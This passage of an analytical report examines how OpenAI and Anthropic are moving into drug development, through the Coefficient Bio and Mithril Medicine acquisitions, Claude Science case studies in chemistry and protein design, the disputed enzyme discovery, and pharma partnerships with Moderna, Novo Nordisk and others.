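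One of the seven task categories, "validation and operations", includes troubleshooting, quality control, judging whether a plan is feasible, operational planning and assessing the risks of moving toward human studies. In the published example, which is about quality control, the model has to review a study of DNA from the livers of 80 patients and 40 healthy people, in which the researchers concluded that the disease speeds up aging of the liver. It should point out, among other errors, that the researchers used an aging measure developed for blood and that their correction for differences between batches could distort the comparison between patients and healthy people.

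A program team would benefit from catching such mistakes before it spent money on the result, but the task doesn't involve a schedule, a budget or a contractor. Some other tasks in the category may come closer, since its definition includes operational planning, but every LifeSciBench problem is self-contained. The model receives the material once and gives one answer. It can't request a missing document, and nothing changes after it replies.

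Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out collaboration between fields, the generation of new data, and financial and operational constraints. OpenAI recommends studying models in real research settings over longer periods. *TxBench-PP*, an outside benchmark that tests 100 decisions in preclinical pharmacology, has similar limits and excludes full program histories. In DrugDiscoveryBench, Scale AI found that agents were generally competent at the science but failed some tasks because their work did not stay coherent over many steps. Changing the software around the model raised some agents' scores by as much as 17 points. That gives some support to the idea behind the Orchestra purchase, although tasks in early drug discovery are still much shorter than a drug program.

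A test of program management would have to run for months or simulate months of work. Evaluators could give an agent the records of a finished program week by week, including ambiguous emails, revised plans and reports of late batches. They could then compare when the agent flagged each problem with when the managers noticed it, and count the false alarms. The records would leave out much of what people learned in conversation, and they could not show what would have happened if the company had followed the agent's advice. Testing that would require using agents in live programs and comparing those programs with similar ones run in the usual way.

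## What Anthropic bought with Coefficient Bio

Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio about six months before OpenAI bought Orchestra. Anthropic reportedly paid around $400 million for a company less than a year old, with fewer than ten employees and no known product.

The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* first reported the deal on April 2, 2026, citing one person with knowledge of it. A day later, *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (Newcomer, 2026) put the price at just over $400 million in Anthropic stock. Newcomer had a letter that Dimension, the venture capital firm that owned half of Coefficient, had sent its investors. The letter is good evidence because a firm that misstated a price to its investors could face legal trouble. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio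 in $400M deal* reports that the deals database PitchBook lists the same figure, but PitchBook may have taken it from the press.

Anthropic and Dimension declined to comment to Newcomer. Anthropic has since named the purchase in the prospectus for its initial public offering, part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26. In the passage quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026), Anthropic lists Coefficient among its investments in life sciences expertise, along with hiring industry experts and building a molecular biology lab, but gives no price.

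The deal's dollar value depends on what Anthropic's shares were worth. The newsletter Wyde puts the deal at about 0.1% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. In May, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. If Anthropic priced the $400 million in shares it paid for Coefficient at the earlier valuation, sellers who kept them would have held about $950 million in stock by then (400 × 900 ÷ 380), or somewhat less if Anthropic issued other shares in between.

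### A company with almost no public record

Coefficient was based in New York. Newcomer dates its formal founding to eight months before the sale, or about August 2025, while The Information puts it in the fall. The chief executive, Aris Theologis, had been chief business officer of the protein design company Evozyne and a vice president at the life sciences firm Paragon Biosciences. The chief technology officer, Nathan Frey, had been a research scientist at the drug company Genentech and its machine-learning group, Prescient Design. Samuel Stanton was another co-founder.

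Stanton and Frey had worked on AI models that design proteins and antibodies. According to Wyde, cells could produce, or "express", 97% to 100% of the designs, and the work won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. A protein has to be expressed before anyone can test it, but expression doesn't show that it binds its target, let alone treats a disease. The award came more than a year before Coefficient existed, so the models probably belonged to a former employer, and Anthropic was hiring people who knew how to build such models.

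Newcomer describes Coefficient's project as building AI models for biological research, with the goal of artificial superintelligence for science. The Information describes a platform that would use AI to plan drug research and development, manage clinical regulatory strategy and identify new drug opportunities. Both may be right, since such a platform would need capable models.

The Information's account is closer to managing drug development. A regulatory strategy covers which patients to study, what result would count as success and when to consult the regulator. Suppose a company could apply for approval in three years with one trial, or in five years with stronger evidence from two trials (the figures are invented). Coefficient's platform would presumably have helped it choose. Orchestra's software would then keep the chosen plan up to date.

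However, that description comes from a single anonymous source and doesn't show how much of the platform worked. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reported that the source had not explained what Coefficient would add to Anthropic's work and that the startup had mostly operated in secret.

Dimension's letter does allow a rough estimate of how little money had gone into the company. Newcomer reports that the firm boasted of an internal rate of return of 38,513%. This is an annual growth rate, so it makes a large gain over a few months look enormous. A return of 38,513% multiplies an investment by about 386 in a year:

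over eight months: 386^(8/12) ≈ 53

over six months: 386^(6/12) ≈ 20

Dimension's half of the company sold for about $200 million. Dimension would have put in about $3.8 million (200 ÷ 53) if it had invested everything at the founding, or about $10 million if it had invested two months later. The estimate would change if it had made several payments on different dates, but the total was probably small.

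### People, technology or speed

The price comes to more than $40 million per employee. Dimension owned about half of the company, so only about half of the money could go to the founders, the staff and any other investors.

The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* interprets the price as a bet on what the researchers could build at Anthropic, more than a valuation of their existing work. The team's background supports this, since few groups of ten combine antibody-design research with experience running drug companies. Anthropic put the whole team into its Health Care Life Sciences group, led by Eric Kauderer-Abrams.

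If Anthropic had wanted only the people, it could have offered them jobs without paying Dimension, but buying the company had some advantages. The team would arrive together, Anthropic would own the startup's code and plans, and Dimension would have no reason to sue. Buyers also often make founders' shares conditional on their staying for several years, in which case part of the price works more like a salary.

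The case that Anthropic was buying technology is weaker. Coefficient Bio had been valued at a few million dollars less than a year before the deal, and it would have needed an extraordinary result for its software alone to be worth $400 million. Ten people can build an impressive prototype in eight months, though, and Anthropic presumably saw work that outsiders did not.

Speed seems to better explain why Anthropic paid so much. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's revenue was growing mainly in coding, enterprise search and general productivity, and that its life sciences product was not yet deeply integrated into customers' work. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind two weeks after the Coefficient deal. Recruiting a comparable team one person at a time could have taken Anthropic much of the year, and it could afford to overpay because the price was 0.1% of the company. Anthropic probably paid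 for a team it could put to work immediately, with any usable technology as a bonus.

*Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) called Anthropic a biotech company "of sorts" after the deal. That is somewhat overstated, since Coefficient had no publicly known drug candidate.

OpenAI bought a more developed product when it acquired Orchestra:

| | Coefficient Bio | Orchestra Bio |
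|---|---|---|
| Age at sale | About eight months | Four to five years |
| Employees | Fewer than 10 | About 20 |
| Product | None known publicly | Program-management software, public for 14 months |
| Reported purpose | Biology models; planning research and regulatory strategy | Tracking tasks, delays and options in a drug program |
| Sale price | About $400 million in stock | Not disclosed |
| Where the team went | Health Care Life Sciences group | Rosalind |

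Orchestra's $20 million is the funding it raised, not the price OpenAI paid, so it doesn't show that Anthropic paid 20 times as much when it bought Coefficient for $400 million. The comparable figure for Coefficient is the few million dollars that Dimension seems to have invested.

### The products the team joined

Anthropic introduced Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, about six months before it bought Coefficient, whose team had no part in the launch. The product connects Anthropic's general Claude models to software and sources that scientists already use, such as Benchling's laboratory records and PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

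In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, a workbench that links Claude to scientific databases and analysis tools. Its purpose is similar to that of OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench. It came out less than three months after the purchase, so much of the work was probably under way before the Coefficient Bio team arrived. It is unclear whether the team contributed.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes two uses of Claude Science. The simpler one starts with a sample that a contract laboratory had made and measured. After making a molecule, chemists have to confirm that it is the right one and that it is pure. They usually do this with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows the molecule's hydrogen atoms as peaks, and liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates the sample into its components and weighs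 them.

A user gave Claude Opus 5 the instruments' raw files and a short request in plain language. For the NMR file, the request named the main processing steps and asked for the spectrum and its peaks. Claude wrote and ran code to turn the raw signal into a spectrum, then listed 18 peaks with a hydrogen count for each. It noted that four broad peaks probably came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and suggested adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this test. When Claude received the file with the results, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

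The LC-MS file was in the instrument manufacturer's undocumented format. Claude worked out how the format stored its data and checked its reading by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. It then calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The user received charts, a purity table, the molecule's mass, reusable code and a list of caveats, including that this type of instrument measures mass only to the nearest whole unit.

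The two analyses ran in parallel and took 23 and 19 minutes. Anthropic says the work usually takes a chemist 30 to 60 minutes per sample, but the laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each NMR spectrum. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, a normal delay when chemists work through samples one at a time and other jobs come up. A company could avoid some of that wait by analyzing the files itself, but its program would finish earlier only if the next task on the critical path depended on the result.

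This was also a single routine sample, and it was what the laboratory expected. A harder test would include samples with the wrong molecule or a hidden impurity, since catching those is the main reason for doing the analysis.

### Designing proteins for 15 targets

Anthropic's second example, a larger experiment published on August 18, tested whether Claude could design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. Specialized AI models for designing binders already exist, but an expert often spends days or weeks running them in the right order and sorting the results.

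Anthropic gave that job to two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, in Claude Science. It supplied a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design, a collection of papers, internet access and graphics processors to run the specialized models. Claude could also use Google Drive, Slack, Gmail and bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review. Staff approved requests to run code or reach the network and kept the sessions going, but gave no scientific guidance once the work began.

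For each target, Claude chose where on the protein a binder should attach. It used publicly available models to generate a three-dimensional shape, find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and predict how the resulting protein would bind to the target. It repeated these steps to improve the designs, checked whether cells could make them and whether they would stay dissolved, and selected 30 to send to the laboratory.

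Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27%. Anthropic says typical campaigns succeed with 10% to 15%.

| Model and setup | Time limit | Computing limit (graphics processor hours) | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 | 26.7% |
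| Mythos Preview, a separate session for each target | 24 hours | 2,500 per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic ran the separate sessions to see whether concentrating on one target would help. Those sessions also had more computing power per target, since 12,500 hours spread over all the targets leaves fewer than 1,000 for each. Two targets appeared only in the separate sessions. The improvement may therefore come partly from extra computing or a different mix of targets.

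Claude produced at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. If each design had a 12% chance of binding, about the rate in typical campaigns, a set of 30 would contain at least one binder about 98% of the time (1 − 0.88³⁰). Real targets vary much more than this calculation assumes, and Claude's success rate on individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The overall share of designs that bound, and how tightly they bound, are better evidence of skill than the number of targets with at least one binder.

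Scientists measure binding strength by the concentration at which half of the target is bound, so a lower number means tighter binding. Anthropic counted anything below 10 nanomolar as high affinity, and Claude's designs reached that level on at least six targets. On at least four, its best design matched or beat the best published result.

One of the harder targets was TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. Mythos Preview failed on it, but Opus 4.8 made several binders, some of which attached to the human, monkey and mouse versions. In a real program, this would let a company study the same molecule in animals before giving it to people. Anthropic doesn't know why Opus 4.8, generally the weaker model, did better.

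None of Claude's 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, a smooth bacterial protein that offers little to hold on to. Claude produced three weak binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein that other researchers had designed, and Anthropic counts that target among the 14 successes. Anthropic had chosen a 16th target but left it out because the protein clumped together and gave unclear results.

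The comparison with human experts is indirect. Adaptyv earlier ran design competitions on some of the same targets, including RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. In the separate sessions, 40% of Mythos Preview's RBX1 designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs, and its top-ranked design beat the winner from 245 entries. But the competitors worked earlier and with their own resources, while each of Claude's sessions could use the equivalent of about 100 graphics processors running for a day. A fairer test would give specialists the same tools, computing power and deadline, then send both sets of designs to the laboratory without labels.

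Most of the targets were also standard benchmarks with many published results. Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original, and included two newer targets to reduce the risk that Claude was relying on known answers. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the binding measurements.

The Coefficient founders specialized in protein design, but Anthropic does not credit them with the experiment in its account. The experiment also did not produce a drug candidate. Minibinders are not a standard type of medicine, and Anthropic describes a tight binder of any type as only the first step toward a drug-like molecule. Claude finished its designs within two days, but laboratory testing of such designs still takes weeks.

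Anthropic acknowledges that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations, and says it wants Claude eventually to run the entire process. Claude Science already has some of the access it would need to do that. An agent that can read a team's Gmail and Slack could notice a contractor's message about a late batch, as Orchestra's agents are expected to. But neither of Anthropic's examples included a program schedule that would show whether the delay mattered.

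## Anthropic's own drug programs and the purchase of Mithril Medicine

When Anthropic introduced Claude Science at the end of June 2026, it also announced that it would develop drugs itself. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company had "decided to start running some drug programs ourselves" (WTOP, *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool*, 2026). Anthropic would therefore need to manage contractors, budgets and filing dates, in addition to selling tools to people who manage them.

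### Drugs that other companies don't want to develop

Anthropic plans to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and to concentrate on the early, preclinical stage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Anthropic said it is doing this because the work fits its mission and because firsthand experience will help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry.

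In October, Anthropic expanded on the second reason, arguing that delays are scattered throughout drug development and that the best way to find them is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). This makes sense because drug companies keep most program records confidential. A supplier sees only what its customers share, but in its own program Anthropic can see every late shipment and misunderstood email.

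At the June event, Anthropic said Claude had analyzed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and picked 32 candidates for computational screening. Choosing among those candidates is harder, because a developer also needs to know whether it can find enough patients for a trial and whether doctors can measure an improvement within a year or two.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, argued that tools of this kind could cut drug development from about 12 years to seven or eight. He attributed roughly 40% of the time to waiting for information and to operational delays, and expected the rest, mostly animal studies and human trials, to shrink little. On his own figures, that forecast is close to the best possible case. The delays take up about 4.8 years, so reaching eight years would mean removing more than four fifths of them, and reaching seven would mean saving slightly more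 time than they take up.

Stopping at the preclinical stage leaves the expensive trials to someone else, and a disease is usually neglected because companies doubt that sales would cover the cost of those trials. Free or cheap preclinical work could still change a company's decision about whether to develop a treatment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a treatment would earn $400 million if approved, preclinical work costs $30 million and succeeds 50% of the time, and trials cost $60 million and succeed 20% of the time. A company that did the preclinical work itself would expect to earn $40 million and spend $60 million. If Anthropic gave it a drug that was ready for trials, it would expect to earn $80 million and spend $60 million on the trials. If the trials cost $100 million, however, the company would still expect to lose money.

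Anthropic has not said who would pay for trials of its drugs. It told Reuters that it was not competing with drug and biotech companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, takes this as a hint that the company may license its discoveries to them. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* notes that drugmakers may worry about competition anyway.

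### The Bay Area lab

In September, Anthropic confirmed that it had a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters had learned of the lab from two people familiar with the matter, and Kauderer-Abrams then confirmed it in an interview, according to *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). The lab had been running since the spring, according to *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog article that collects the company's statements.

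The lab is loosely connected to the drug programs. A spokesperson said it was "not for drug discovery specifically", and Anthropic plans to give some laboratory work to outside partners. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes a broader purpose, in which experiments provide feedback on the models' predictions. With its own lab, Anthropic could get results to the model's developers without waiting for a contractor.

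Anthropic also wants robots controlled by Claude to do some of the lab work. In August it released the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that lets Claude operate laboratory instruments. Scientists usually write scripts that tell each machine when to start and what to do. Claude could write these scripts, notice errors and correct them. Deutscher thinks the new lab will probably use the protocol. In its September announcement, though, Anthropic said human scientists did all the lab work. It also said the lab operated only at the two lowest of the four biosafety levels and did not handle pathogens that can infect people.

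### The disputed enzyme discovery

In that September 23 announcement of the lab's first result, Anthropic said that Claude, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched genetic data for 21 hours and picked out a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside its gene. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, and compared its layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

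Biologists said this was a smaller achievement than Anthropic suggested. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the enzyme was already known and that the agents had flagged the repeats around it. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

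The history of CRISPR supports this criticism. Researchers first reported the repeats in 1987, showed about 20 years later that they help bacteria resist viruses, and needed another five years to turn the system into a way of cutting chosen DNA. Nobody yet knows what ART does. It could prove very useful, but so far it is neither a drug target nor a tool for making drugs.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a different objection. He said his team had already found the pattern after studying these enzymes for four years. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, but he said he would stop using Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’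 CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) described the dispute as ongoing in October.

If Anthropic is right, Claude took less than a day to reach a result that specialists had found separately, which is impressive even if they found it first. The result is poor evidence of what Claude can do if Mestre's suspicion is right. Anthropic could make its denial more convincing by letting an outsider examine its team's instructions to the agents, the agents' searches and the model's training data.

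### One employee and 11 outside labs

Mithril Medicine gives a better idea of how Claude might help run a drug program. Cody Tranbarger, its only full-time employee, founded the company to develop treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles. Anthropic reportedly bought Mithril in July 2026, within weeks of announcing its own drug programs, and disclosed the purchase on October 27 in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

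Tranbarger used Claude to handle contracts and logistics and to coordinate experiments with 11 outside labs, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表 6社と共同研究、筋ジストロフィー薬は自社で開発* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Claude also took over much of the company's other administration. For one of the two diseases, Mithril went from an idea to promising results in mice in less than 18 months.

This kind of work involves many small tasks. An experimental antibody might go from a company that makes the DNA to one that produces the protein in cells, then to a lab that measures how well it binds, an animal facility and finally a lab that examines the muscle. At each step, someone has to compare quotes, agree on confidentiality and ownership of the results, write instructions, book a start date, ship samples at the right temperature and check that the data are complete. Eleven labs form 55 possible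 pairs, and although most pairs would never need to exchange anything, each one that does adds a shipment or file that can get lost.

An agent can draft the agreements, compare a lab's proposed schedule with the date the sample will arrive, and follow up on a missing data file. These tasks are mostly reading and writing, which language models do well, and a person can check many of the results quickly. The serious errors would be ones that nobody notices until the experiment is over, such as the wrong dose in the instructions to the animal facility.

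The labs did the physical experiments. Tranbarger had to take responsibility for the agreements, since an AI model can't be a party to a contract. A sole founder would ordinarily also choose the disease, decide which antibody to test in animals and judge whether the results justified spending more money. Claude may have influenced those decisions, so administration and scientific judgment were probably harder to separate in practice than a list of tasks suggests.

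It is hard to tell how much time Claude saved, because there is no similar company without Claude to compare Mithril with. A one-person company can also move fast simply because it has no committees or other departments to wait for. And Anthropic chose to buy a company whose experiment had worked, while other founders may have used Claude the same way and ended up with a failed antibody. The evidence better supports the conclusion that one person with Claude can keep 11 labs working on a program up to its first animal results. Without such help, a founder would normally hire a project manager or consultant to do much of this work.

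### How the antibody should work

Mithril's most advanced program is for LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, which affects children. A supporting layer called the basement membrane surrounds muscle fibers. The protein laminin α2, made from the LAMA2 gene, helps hold this layer together and attach it to the fibers. Without the protein, muscle contractions easily damage the fibers, and the muscle gradually wastes away. No existing treatment changes the course of the disease.

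Replacing the gene is difficult because its coding sequence is about twice as long as the virus most often used in gene therapy can carry. Mithril is trying to make better use of a related protein, laminin α4, which patients' muscles already produce in large amounts. Laminin α4 can't do the job of laminin α2, partly because it attaches poorly to muscle cells.

The proposed drug is a bispecific antibody, one that binds to two different molecules. One part attaches to laminin α4 in the basement membrane, and the other to a molecule on the surface of the muscle cell. The antibody links the two, restoring some of the connection that laminin α2 would normally provide.

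This may be only a partial repair. Laminin α2 molecules also link to one another to form a network. Laminin α4 lacks the section needed for this, and an antibody that fastens it to the cell would not supply that section. The disease can also affect the nerves and brain, and antibodies in the blood reach the brain only in small amounts. Patients would probably need repeated doses for many years.

### The mouse study

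Mithril tested the antibody in mice that lack laminin α2, so their disease has the same basic cause as the children's. 日本時事新聞, citing Anthropic's technical report on the study, reports that mice given one form of the antibody had about twice the maximum muscle force and grip strength of control mice, which received the same kind of fluid without the drug.

The result is preliminary, and chance can produce large differences between small groups. Suppose that three of eight untreated mice died in such a study and none of eight treated mice did (the figures are invented). The drug would seem to have prevented every death, but if it had no effect, chance alone would put all three deaths in the untreated group 10% of the time:

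56 ÷ 560 = 0.10

If the drug had no effect, there would be a 10% chance that all three deaths were among untreated mice (56 of the 560 ways to choose three mice from 16). Biologists usually require a probability below 5%, so these deaths would not show that the drug prolongs life. They would be compatible with a large benefit or with none.

A doubling of strength could be convincing even in groups of eight, depending on how much the mice varied. If the typical spread in strength within each group was 25% of the control average, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups would be about half that, or 12.5%, and the doubling would be eight times as large as the uncertainty. With a spread of 75%, it would be less than three times as large.

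If the weakest control mice died before the strength tests, the control group would look stronger than it was, and the measurements would understate the antibody's benefit. But Mithril tested more than one form of the antibody, and the best of several results tends to look better than it will when someone repeats the experiment. Grip strength also depends partly on how the handler pulls the mouse away from the bar, so the handlers should not know which mice received the drug.

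Repeating the experiment with larger groups, ideally in a different lab, would settle much of this. The repeat should also include healthy mice, because a very weak mouse that doubles its strength may still be far weaker than normal.

Even a successful repeat would leave the main questions about patients unanswered. A child's muscles must contain enough laminin α4 for the antibody to bind, and the child may already have lost muscle that no bridge can restore. Laminin α4 is also common in the walls of blood vessels, so toxicologists will need to check what happens when the antibody binds there. Studies that follow small groups of sick mice for a short time can't rule out rare or slow-developing harm.

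The result may be more informative than that of an average mouse study. Many animal tests fail to predict what happens in people because researchers have to imitate a disease whose cause they don't fully understand. Here a single missing protein causes the disease in both mice and people, and the treatment acts directly on the effects of its absence. The study is a good reason to continue the program, but it is too early to expect a medicine from it.

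### From mice to a trial in late 2028

Anthropic says human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest, if the antibody remains effective in further tests. The program took 18 months to get the mouse results, so it probably started in late 2024 or the first half of 2025 and would reach human trials after about three and a half to four years. The cancer review's averages for discovery and preclinical work add up to 5.5 years. This comparison favors Mithril because it uses the earliest date for one program and an average for others.

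Much of the work that usually delays a program remains to be done. A manufacturer has to develop cells that make the antibody reliably, which is often harder for a bispecific antibody because its parts can join in the wrong combinations. It then has to make matching batches for the safety studies and for patients. Toxicologists need an animal species in which the antibody binds to both its targets, and they may have to study young animals because the patients are children.

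Regulators will also want detailed records that outside inspectors can check. In a company's first mouse experiment, it can often correct a shipping mistake by sending another tube. In a formal safety study, the same mistake could delay the study by months, which might hold up the whole program. Claude's record at Mithril over the past 18 months is therefore only a partial guide to how it will perform over the next two years.

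Anthropic plans to extend Claude's role into human trials as its programs and those of its partners advance, according to 龙's article *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Tranbarger has joined Anthropic to continue the research and start several new programs.

### A user of the method instead of a product

When OpenAI bought Orchestra, it got program management software built for many customers. Anthropic's purchase of Mithril brought in someone who had done similar work with a general model, along with the drugs that work produced. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor 龙 gives a price for Mithril.

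Tranbarger's way of working may be hard to transfer to a large company. A founder who has read every contract and spoken to every lab can notice when Claude has misunderstood something, and can remember part of the program's record, at least for one or two programs. At a large drug company, that knowledge is spread over dozens of people, which is why Orchestra's agents need a shared record of the program.

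If Tranbarger runs five programs with 11 labs each, there will be 55 relationships to manage, too many to track from memory. Anthropic would then need to build or buy something like Orchestra's shared plan, or hire more people.

If Anthropic kept Mithril's emails, contracts, schedules and results, it could test newer models by replaying the program to them. Orchestra may have similar records from its customers, but OpenAI would need their permission to use them for this. Because Anthropic owns Mithril, it would mainly need to respect the agreements with the 11 labs. However, one small program is not much to learn from, and a model tuned to it might mostly learn a single founder's habits.

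Running its own programs also gives Anthropic a direct stake in whether the advice is good. A customer loses time if Orchestra's software overlooks a late batch, but if Claude overlooks one in the muscular dystrophy program, Anthropic itself pays for the delay and the children who might benefit wait longer.

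## What Moderna, Novo Nordisk and other drug companies use

Drug companies mostly buy general models, research tools and help with documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they still manage their drug programs themselves. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, buys from both.

### OpenAI and Moderna

Moderna, best known for its Covid-19 vaccine, was an early OpenAI customer. In early 2023 it gave its staff mChat, an internal chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. In April 2024 the two companies announced that Moderna had also adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, and that its employees had used it to make more than 750 custom assistants.

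One of these assistants summarized contracts. Another, Dose ID, was much more closely related to drug development. It checked the vaccine dose that a trial team had chosen by analyzing clinical data and applying standard criteria. It gave the team its reasoning with charts and references, but the team still made the decision. A second check is useful because the dose affects the later trials and the amount of vaccine the factory must make.

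Moderna was also among the first organizations to apply GPT-Rosalind to research and discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI*, which cites OpenAI's April 2026 launch announcement. TechTarget's *OpenAI debuts AI model GPT-Rosalind to speed up drug discovery* also describes early-stage research. Neither article names a medicine or task that Moderna used the model for. One guess is that it might help choose between RNA sequences, since Moderna makes its medicines from messenger RNA and OpenAI tested the model on RNA with Dyno Therapeutics.

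### Novo Nordisk and OpenAI

On April 14, 2026, two days before the release of GPT-Rosalind, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced a much broader agreement with OpenAI. It covers drug discovery, manufacturing, the supply chain, sales and office operations. OpenAI also helps train Novo's roughly 68,800 employees to use AI. Novo planned to start with pilot projects and reach "full integration by the end of 2026". The announcement doesn't define full integration, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether Novo met the deadline.

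Novo had a commercial reason to hurry. It was first to sell the current generation of obesity drugs but then lost market share to Eli Lilly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026). Novo did not disclose the financial terms.

In June, OpenAI added that GPT-Rosalind would help Novo's researchers connect evidence from papers, genetic data, protein structures and experiments. Mishal Patel, who leads AI for Novo's research and development, was more cautious and welcomed the opportunity to "explore" how the model could support drug discovery, which sounds like an early evaluation.

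### Novo Nordisk and Anthropic

Novo was already using Anthropic's Claude to write clinical documents, which describe a trial's plan or results. In a case study in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, Louise Lind Skov, Novo's director of content digitalisation, describes the company as one of the first to automate documents in drug development. Novo reports large time savings.

Writing a trial report is a good task for a language model because much of the work is turning existing tables and plans into text, and a medical writer can check each statement against the data. The report can also delay an application for approval, because a company can't apply until it has reported its last trial.

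On September 16, 2026, Novo and Anthropic announced a second use. According to Novo Nordisk's *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026), Novo's scientists and computing teams will identify problems in drug discovery, and the two companies will develop solutions together. Novo will first test Claude Science on specific research and development tasks. It will also use Anthropic's models to write software. Novo again gave no financial details, according to Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026).

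| Agreement | Date | Tools | Stage of work | Terms disclosed | First-hand source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Moderna, general tools | Early 2023, expanded by April 2024 | mChat, ChatGPT Enterprise | Whole company, including a check on trial doses | No price | The companies' April 2024 announcement |
| OpenAI and Moderna, GPT-Rosalind | April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | Early research | No price | OpenAI's launch announcement |
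| OpenAI and Novo Nordisk | April 2026, GPT-Rosalind from June | OpenAI's models, staff training, GPT-Rosalind | Discovery to sales | No price; full integration by the end of 2026 | Novo Nordisk and OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Novo Nordisk, documents | Before September 2026 | Claude | Clinical documents | No price | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and Novo Nordisk, research | September 2026 | Claude Science, Claude for software | Research and development | No price; starts with a test | Novo Nordisk |

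These first-hand sources are announcements and marketing, so they are reliable for dates and products but weak evidence of how much anyone uses the tools. The contracts are not public.

### Office work and research

More drug company employees probably use AI for office work than for any other purpose. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, told Anthropic that roughly 60,000 employees, in departments from research to human resources, use the company's Claude-based assistant, Concierge, every day. That figure covers any use, from shortening an email to planning an experiment.

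When GPT-Rosalind launched, Moderna, Amgen and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific were using it for research analysis. Sean Bruich, Amgen's head of AI and data, spoke of the "potential to accelerate" the delivery of medicines. Thermo Fisher is an unusual customer because it also runs trials and manufactures drugs for other companies. If it used AI to coordinate that work, many drug programs could benefit at once, but OpenAI mentioned only research and discovery.

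Genentech uses Claude in its laboratory work. Aviv Regev, its head of research and early development, describes the goal as "closed-loop discovery", in which a system designs an experiment, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one. The system would have to do some scheduling, since it would need to know which instruments and samples are available. But managing a series of experiments in one laboratory is a much smaller job than managing a drug program with outside contractors and regulators.

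### Document writing

Besides Novo, the diagnostics company Cepheid uses Claude to draft and refine regulatory documents for its tests. Anthropic also offers help with protocols, the detailed plans for clinical trials. Claude looks up FDA guidance and similar past trials, then writes a draft for statisticians and regulatory staff to review.

Anthropic's sample protocol shows why they need to review it. It describes a Phase 2 trial of an invented Parkinson's drug with 120 patients, 40 each on a low dose, a high dose and a placebo. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on a symptom scale when patients' scores typically vary by eight points. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group gives:

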